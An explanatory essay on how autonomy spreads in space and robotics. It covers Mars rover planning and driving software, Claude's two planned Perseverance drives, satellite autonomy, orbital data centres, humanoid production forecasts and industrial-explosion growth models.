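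Less than a day into the test, Remote Agent failed to turn the engine off. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the cause was a timing error between two parts of the program, and this error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. The program controlled the spacecraft for 35 hours over two sessions and met all its objectives, including recovery from four simulated failures. That is good evidence of capability, but the team chose which failures to simulate, and 35 hours is far short of regular service.

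The service lag was about five and a half years in Earth orbit and 24 years on Mars. By late 2004, a similar planner was handling routine operations on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite that had already finished its main mission. Regular service on Mars started on 5 October 2023, when On Board Planner took over the Perseverance rover's schedule.

Before Perseverance had On Board Planner, it started each activity at a time that people on Earth had fixed in advance, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). Operators had to allow plenty of extra time, and activities on the older Curiosity rover took an average of 28 per cent less time than they were allocated. On Board Planner can use the spare time when an activity ends early. By December 2025 it had run more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026,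 *Trusted AI on Mars*). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10 per cent. JPL began developing the planner in 2016, and it entered service seven years later, a period that included the flight to Mars and more than two years on the surface.

### Rovers that drive themselves

The figures for most of the rovers below come from *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026). The figure for Curiosity comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

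| Rover | Landed | Autonomous share of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | Limited hazard detection only |
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | About 5% |
| Curiosity | 2012 | About 6% |
| Perseverance | 2021 | About 90% |

The 90 per cent figure for Perseverance is the share of driving in which the navigation software evaluated the terrain, according to a paper quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*. But in *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only 75 per cent of its distance up to December 2025. For most of the rest, it followed a path sent from Earth, and on some of those drives it probably mapped the ground without using the map to steer. The 75 per cent share is still far above those of the earlier rovers.

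Much of the improvement came from faster image processing. Perseverance has a second main processor and a specialised chip that speeds up the analysis of camera images. It averaged 93 metres an hour when steering itself and 82 when following a path planned on Earth, although the human-planned drives were probably on harder ground. On 19 June 2025 it drove a record 411.7 metres in one day, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Opportunity's longest drive in one day was 219 metres. Perseverance took five years and four months to drive the length of a marathon, less than half Opportunity's time, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). NASA (2026) announced that it passed Opportunity's record for total distance on 11 October 2026.

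Rovers also choose some of their own science targets. A program called AEGIS searches camera images for rocks that match the scientists' criteria and points an instrument at them. NASA first used it on Opportunity in 2010, then on Curiosity in 2016 and later on Perseverance. Its developers reported in 2017 that on Curiosity it picked the kind of target scientists wanted 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 24 per cent for aiming blindly.

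None of this software needed a language model, and most of it came before the recent gains in general-purpose AI.

### A rover with a 1990s processor

The Perseverance rover's main processor, the RAD750, is a radiation-hardened version of a chip that Apple began using in its computers in 1997. The small helicopter Ingenuity, which travelled to Mars with the rover, used a Snapdragon 801, a phone chip from 2014. When they landed in February 2021, the rover's processor design was about 23 years old and the helicopter's about seven.

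Radiation in space can change a stored 1 to a 0 or permanently damage a circuit. Manufacturers harden chips against it with special materials and circuit designs, then test them for years. Few customers need such chips, so new ones appear rarely. In 2022 NASA hired the chip maker Microchip to develop a processor with at least 100 times the computing capacity of those already used in space.

Ingenuity could use a phone chip because it was a low-cost experiment and the rover's mission would continue if it failed. NASA planned up to five flights, starting in April 2021, and the helicopter made 72 before damaging its rotors in January 2024. People planned each route, but Ingenuity had to keep itself stable and track its position from camera images. The most likely cause of the accident was sandy ground with too few visible features to track. Perseverance's visual position tracking has the same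 weakness. Maimone and colleagues found that one bland 75-metre stretch accounted for 42 per cent of all tracking failures.

Perseverance also carries a commercial Snapdragon processor, which it originally used to communicate with Ingenuity. That chip is more than 20 times as fast as the main processor, so engineers began using it to find the rover's position by comparing the rover's pictures with a map made from orbit. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) confirms that the chip now locates the rover.

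The chip's memory has at least 46 faulty bits, roughly one in 370 million, so the rover avoids the bad areas and repeats the calculation until two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the first full run, on 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical positions. Repeating the calculation can make up for an unhardened chip when the rover is parked and can wait a few minutes, but it would be much less useful during a landing.

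### No spare rover

Faster chips alone wouldn't remove the delay, because a bad update could end a mission that nobody can repair. JPL tests new driving software on a full-size replica of Perseverance. Tests of one update began in November 2024, but engineers had removed some of the replica's wheel motors to see how long they would last. Perseverance switched to the new software in August 2025, with some features turned off until the tests were complete.

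Caution also limits how the rover uses its existing software. At landing, its self-driving system could not drive on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover in sand. In spring 2024, steep and rocky ground kept the system from driving for two months. JPL later raised the limit after running simulations. The maker of a warehouse robot could have tested it on a steeper ramp and replaced it if it fell.

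How cautiously engineers update a spacecraft's software depends on what the mission still has to do. They sent small software fixes to Curiosity about every nine months during its first ten years, but about every 30 months to Perseverance, which has to keep working for a possible mission to collect its samples. The International Space Station needs much less caution because astronauts can replace a faulty computer. In April 2025, Meta and the consultancy Booz Allen announced that a version of Meta's language model Llama was running there, only seven months after that version's release.

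### Claude plans two drives on Mars

A general-purpose model first planned a rover's route on Mars in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers gave Anthropic's Claude the images and data that human planners use. The model used orbital images and slope measurements to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints, where the rover starts a new instruction.

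Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The two drives made up about 1 per cent of the distance the rover had covered by then.

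Claude ran on Earth, and Perseverance drove between waypoints using its own navigation software, which was already driving it successfully. JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not received showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover drivers divided the route more finely there.

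The engineers estimate that this method would halve planning time. That is plausible, but two drives are too few to establish it, and neither organisation has published timings. To test coupling, JPL could have human planners and several generations of models plan the same past routes, then count the corrections reviewers make to each plan.

The adaptation lag was short. In March 2024, 21 months before the drives, Anthropic released its first Claude models that could interpret images. The model was used for office work and left the rover's hardware and software unchanged, which is why space was not the last field to adopt this capability. Regular use seems to be further off. Ten months after the drives, Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, described generative AI as something the team was still exploring.

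### Satellites that sort images and avoid collisions

Earth-observation satellites have a simpler use for AI. They can take more pictures than they can send down, and clouds spoil many of the pictures. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy images in orbit. That was eight years after AlexNet, whereas detecting pedestrians from a car came roughly three years after it.

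In July 2025, JPL ran a test on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The satellite looked about 500 kilometres ahead along its path, and onboard software found the clouds and chose where to point the camera, all within 90 seconds. JPL plans to use the same method to find storms, fires and eruptions. In the 2000s, Earth Observing-1 had already detected eruptions and scheduled its own follow-up images, but it had to pass over a place before it could react.

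Collision avoidance is a much larger deployment. SpaceX's Starlink satellites receive predictions of close approaches and move by themselves if the risk of a collision is above a set limit. SpaceX reported 144,404 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or about 790 a day, up from about 25,000 in the same months two years earlier.

The number of Starlink satellites had almost doubled and SpaceX had lowered the risk at which they move, so the near-sixfold rise doesn't mean that orbits became six times as dangerous. But the figures show machines making hundreds of safety decisions a day in regular service. More than 7,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit by then, compared with the roughly 4,000 driverless cars that Waymo had in September 2026. Avoiding a satellite collision is easier than driving, because orbits are predictable and a small change of speed hours ahead is usually enough.

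### Data centres in orbit

Companies also want to put large numbers of AI chips in space, where some orbits get nearly constant sunlight and the chips would need no land or grid connection. So far they have flown only small systems, though they have announced plans for far larger ones.

| Organisation | Date | Flown or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space (China) | May 2025 | Launched 12 computing satellites out of a planned 2,800 |
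| Starcloud | November 2025 | Launched one satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip |
| Google | November 2025 | Announced two test satellites for early 2027 |
| SpaceX | January 2026 | Asked US regulators to allow up to 1 million satellites |
| Nvidia and SpaceX | 2026 | Presented the Kyber Galaxy design, with launch planned for 2027 |

Starcloud used its H100 chip to run a small Google language model and train a tiny one on Shakespeare's works. This showed that a modern data-centre chip can work in orbit, at least for a short time. But an H100 uses about 700 watts, while the largest data centres on Earth use hundreds of megawatts.

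Google estimates that orbital data centres could become competitive if launches cost about $200 a kilogram, which it thinks possible by the mid-2030s. In 2025, launches cost thousands of dollars a kilogram. If a system weighs 20 kilograms for every kilowatt it supplies, a one-megawatt system weighs 20 tonnes. Launching it would cost $60 million at $3,000 a kilogram and $4 million at $200. On Earth, a megawatt of electricity for five years costs about $3.5 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. At current prices, the launch would cost about 17 times as much as the electricity it saves.

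Cooling is harder in space than the low temperature suggests. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from panels. The power that a panel gives off is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε measures how well the surface radiates. With ε at 0.9 and the panel at 27°C, each square metre radiates about 830 watts from its two sides combined. One megawatt therefore needs about 1,200 square metres of panel, even before counting heat from the Sun and Earth. At 77°C it would need only about 650, so chips that tolerate heat would save a lot of weight. The solar panels would be larger still, at about 3,000 square metres if they convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity.

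Radiation may be less of an obstacle near Earth than on Mars, because Earth's magnetic field gives some protection. When Google exposed its AI chips to a proton beam, the memory began to show errors only at nearly three times the dose Google expects a shielded chip to receive over five years in orbit. But technicians could not replace chips that fail in orbit, so an operator would have to launch spares or accept a gradual loss of capacity.

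## Forecasts of robot numbers and models of industrial growth

Plans for orbital data centres are too recent to check, but the dates in many forecasts about driverless cars and humanoid robots have passed. Companies have promised working machines too early, while banks have underestimated how many humanoids would ship.

### Company deadlines

Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made about driverless cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He chose the forecasts himself and doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff help it, so a more lenient judge might count a few as correct. Elon Musk's 2019 forecast that Tesla would have a million robotaxis operating by 2020, reported by Verdict, was wrong by any standard. Even Waymo had only about 4,000 cars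 in September 2026.

Musk's dates for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, have slipped repeatedly:

| Date of statement | Work in Tesla's factories | Deliveries to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | By the end of 2024 | From 2025 |
| July 2024 | During 2025 | "Hopefully" 2026 |
| January 2026 | No material use yet | – |
| October 2026 | – | Around the end of 2027 |

In April 2024, Tesla expected to make its first outside deliveries of Optimus in 8 to 20 months, and thirty months later it still expected them to be about 14 months away. The 2024 dates come from Morris (2024), the January admission from Electrek (2026), and the newest date from *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

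Tesla started making Optimus in October 2026 on a line designed for a million robots a year. Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because Tesla is still changing parts of the design. He said the AI, the hands and durability were still unsolved problems, and he wants a robot that doesn't wear out after a month.

Tesla's earlier goal was to build 500,000 robots in 2027, which Gary Marcus told The Independent "seems very unlikely". Tesla could still reach it if weekly output rose in a straight line from zero in January to 20,000 in December. But Musk expects early production to be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026), so Marcus is probably right.

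### A pessimist's record

In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, most of which say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more of them in July 2026, some well before they were due. For example, he is confident that before 2028 no robot will be helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed.

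A "no earlier than" prediction can't fail if the event never happens, so this format favours pessimists. Events that did happen are a better test of Brooks's predictions. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose where to be picked up and dropped off. By his own account, Waymo's service in San Francisco seemed to do this eight years early. He doesn't count it, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where the passenger asked. He may well have meant to exclude such a service in 2018, but the case shows how much a score can depend on definitions.

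Brooks was also too cautious about Waymo's expansion. In July 2026 he expected it to reach ten US cities by the end of the year, and it had 15 by September. His prediction that driverless taxis won't serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its total in 2027. He admits he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38 per cent a year.

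In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames bad forecasts on confusing processes that run at different speeds. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software often takes another 20 years to spread, and that hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years, by his estimate, while hype moves much faster than any of these. He supports the intervals with selected examples and dismisses a reader's suggestion that they are getting shorter. The evidence favors the reader on this point, since Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags have shrunk for two centuries.

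### Banks keep raising their numbers

Banks' forecasts for humanoids have moved in the opposite direction from Musk's:

| Bank | Area | Humanoids in 2026 | Humanoids in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | China | 50,000 | 446,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | World | 75,000 | 890,000 |
| Bank of America | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

In June, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). This was the bank's second increase of the year (Popa, 2026, *China humanoid robot forecast doubles to 50,000*). In September, Goldman Sachs more than tripled its forecast of humanoid robot production for 2030 (*Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*, 2026). It now expects the market to be worth $138 billion by 2035,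 up from $38 billion in its early 2024 forecast and $6 billion before that. The Bank of America figures come from Fortune (2026).

Market-research firms counted about 19,000 to 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly all of them Chinese. Morgan Stanley's old forecast was therefore almost certainly too low, and its new one is achievable. But forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise down about as often as up. Several increases in a row suggest that the banks reacted too slowly to earlier growth, or that excitement is now making their forecasts too high.

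The banks and Musk could err in opposite directions because they were forecasting different things. Morgan Stanley expects half-size robots such as Unitree's G1 to make up about 70 per cent of China's shipments in 2026, the financial site Wallstreetcn reports. Few of these are meant for factory work. In a later report, the bank expects only small-scale commercial use in selected tasks in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. It notes that development spending can drive orders before robots become widely useful. Even an accurate forecast of shipments would therefore be of little use for estimating the service lag.

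Goldman also warns that growth could slow if developers of powerful AI hold back for safety reasons. That warning makes sense only if better general AI leads to better robots, so Goldman is assuming that it does.

### Researchers expected laundry before code

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked only a few dozen of the researchers about each AI milestone. The median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of a robot that could fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" was 5.6 years, or early 2022. For a program that could write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm, the median estimate was 8.2 years, or 2024.

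The respondents therefore expected the robot first, but the code came first. OpenAI's Codex could write such code in 2021, while DYNA's napkin-folding robot still worked at about 60 per cent of human speed in its 24-hour run. The researchers made a larger error on mathematics, estimating that AI would take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university contest. Nine years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, though the problems were already public. These errors are in the direction that Moravec's paradox would have predicted.

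Answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. AI Impacts asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave the same chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a real difference between the two events.

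The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of experts how widely AI will be used. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars to provide about 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. The panel also expected generative AI to assist with about 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent. The driverless share would have to grow about 74-fold, compared with about 4.5-fold for the share of work hours. The experts evidently expect physical uses of AI to spread while software uses are still spreading.

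### From 50,000 robots a year to 50 million

Suppose the world makes 50,000 humanoids a year and wants to make 50 million, a little over half the number of cars it produces. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If output is multiplied by g each year, the increase takes

ln(1,000) / ln(g) years

The answer varies widely with the growth rate:

| Growth rate | Increase per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
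|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, 2022–2025 | 9% | 81 |
| Total Falcon 9 launches, 2018–2026 | 38% | 21 |
| Morgan Stanley's forecast for China, 2026–2030 | 73% | 13 |
| Output doubles every year | 100% | 10 |
| Output triples every year | 200% | 6 |
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 300% | 5 |

The rates for arms and humanoids come from Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, annual output would reach about 75 million in 2031. They consider the trend unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

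### The industrial explosion

Some models predict that growth will accelerate because robots can make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, sets out this argument in three stages. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate mental work before physical work, partly because data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. Their view agrees with the first step of the sequence claim, but their model, like many others, assumes coupling.

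In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or other sensors, advises each one and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms three times as well run. Office workers who switch to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones would add another doubling. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

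In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would first take to double:

- **Factory output:** American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the web version gives both figures in billions, evidently a slip). If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might make this two to four times as fast.
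- **Payback time:** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the normal productivity would earn six times as much, or $240,000, and repay a price of $100,000 in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one.

The main text settles on roughly a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years". That difference matters because of the next step in the argument. As production grows, robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the total time for all future doublings is

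nT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2nT

If the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, a thousandfold increase in robots takes about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes three years, the same increase takes about 16 years. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after 6 years in the first case and 18 in the second, so physical limits would have to stop the acceleration at some point.

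The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from very small parts. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on how fast robot numbers could grow. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution doesn't set a limit for engineers, any more than a cheetah's speed limits a machine's. That is fair, but rats also live on food that already exists, while robots would have to mine and refine their own materials. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for either faster or slower growth.

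The first two stages have firmer support, but the factory estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. A rich economy's total physical capital is typically worth around three years of its output. Using that ratio would raise the starting figure from two years to three, before any help from AI.

### Car factories and AI 2027

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, estimates how many robots existing industry could make. He notes that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. Converting half of that capacity by weight would yield about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and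 thinks possible in under five years. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling.

The estimate depends on weight being a good measure of what a factory can make. One reader replied that robots need precise joints and long calibration, which makes them more like medical robots or chip-making equipment than cars. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That figure is a guess too, but the reader is right about the joints. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, a type of precision gearbox, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. A billion of these robots would need 2,000 times that number.

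Todd also assumes that production costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, as they did for solar energy. A thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030. If output rises as fast as the bank predicts, costs would fall by only about 11 per cent per doubling. At that rate, the same thousandfold increase would cut the cost of Todd's robot to about $31,000.

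*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes much faster growth in robot production. In it, superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, directs the conversion of factories in special economic zones with few regulations. Production reaches about a million robots a month in 2028. That annual rate is 160 times Goldman's forecast of 75,000 for all of 2026, which implies a doubling every three to four months for about two years. The scenario depends on superintelligence arriving by 2028 and on governments removing obstacles to this expansion.

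Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion of robot production two to ten times faster than past expansions. In the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter goes further and guesses that robot output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Reaching that level from 50,000 a year would require production to double about every four weeks. The commenter admits that the reasoning is somewhat loose.

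### How fast production grew in wartime

Wartime production shows how quickly industry can expand when money is hardly a constraint. Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth factor of output before and after a sudden rise in demand, where a factor of 2 means that output doubles in a year.

| Product | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
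| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

They conclude from these cases that a surge in demand multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The range leaves out the largest and smallest ratios. The drone figure is also hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of production in Ukraine, though it may reflect the much larger world market for all drones.

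If humanoid output were already doubling every year, a surge of this size would raise the annual growth factor to between 2.8 and 4.4. The thousandfold increase would then take about five to seven years, so wartime experience makes Todd's five years look optimistic but not absurd. It does not support the forum commenter's guess, which requires a 20,000-fold increase in about a year.

Wartime industries also had government help that robot makers may lack. Governments could order factories to change products and guarantee to buy the output. Even with that help, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. On the other hand, a robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table.

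### Factories, gearboxes and magnets

Building new factories delays the start of an expansion more than it limits its eventual size. Tesla's plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière expect an urgent robot factory to take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Fifty million a year would need about 100 such factories, which is well within the scale of the car industry.

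Precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, are the tightest limit on humanoid production. If each humanoid used six planetary and four cycloidal gearboxes, the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, even if no other industry bought any. Hands with many joints, like those in Tesla's design, could triple demand or more, while simple grippers would need fewer gearboxes.

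Suppliers are already expanding. Wallstreetcn reports that the Chinese company Leaderdrive raised its monthly capacity for strain wave gears, another type of reducer, from 50,000 in early 2026 to about 70,000 by June, and planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the end of the year. Meeting that target would roughly double capacity in one year, a rate in line with the ten-year path to 50 million robots. Morgan Stanley still lists precision machining, equipment, skilled labour and the share of usable parts as difficulties.

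Battery supply shouldn't limit the total number of humanoids. If each has a 2 kilowatt-hour battery, 50 million need 100 million kilowatt-hours, or about 5 per cent of the 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries the world makes each year. But a particular company can still run short of batteries. Tesla says battery supply limits how fast it can increase vehicle production, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

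Supplies of rare-earth magnets, which make electric motors small and strong, could limit robot production for political as well as material reasons. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limited supplies from China among the unsolved problems with Optimus. On the rough assumption that each humanoid contains 3 kilograms of these magnets, building 50 million humanoids a year would require 150,000 tonnes, roughly half of current world output. China makes about nine-tenths of the supply and began requiring export licences for some of it in 2025, so an American manufacturer could run out of magnets long before there is a worldwide shortage.

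Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting especially hard limits, because drone makers start from a larger base and depend less on purpose-built factories. A sudden advance in AI could therefore put far more drones than humanoids into use, even if it improved both at the same time.

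### Could AI remove the limits?

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage directly challenges this assumption, because AI could start directing human workers before good robots exist. AI could also redesign robots to use fewer scarce parts.

Their tenfold gain from AI direction is hard to apply to a gearbox factory. If its grinding machines already run day and night, better-directed workers can't produce ten times as many gears without more machines. The most productive firms also tend to have better equipment and more skilled staff, so the separate gains for workers and firms partly overlap. In tweets quoted by a LessWrong reader, the researcher David Manheim argues that the estimate may be too low. He says the best workers could be many times as productive as the average, and AI might bring everyone closer to their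 level. That seems more likely in design and planning than on a production line, where the machines set much of the pace.

Construction times in China and the West give a rough idea of how much time better organisation could save. China can build a factory in six to nine months, while the West takes two years or more to install much the same machines. An AI that brought Western projects up to China's speed would save well over a year. There is much less evidence that it could cut construction time below six months, since concrete still has to set and machine tools still have to arrive.

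Redesigning the gearboxes may be easier than building chips, because gearboxes don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are thousands of times looser. An AI could design a new gear overnight, but engineers would still have to run it for weeks or months to check that it lasts.
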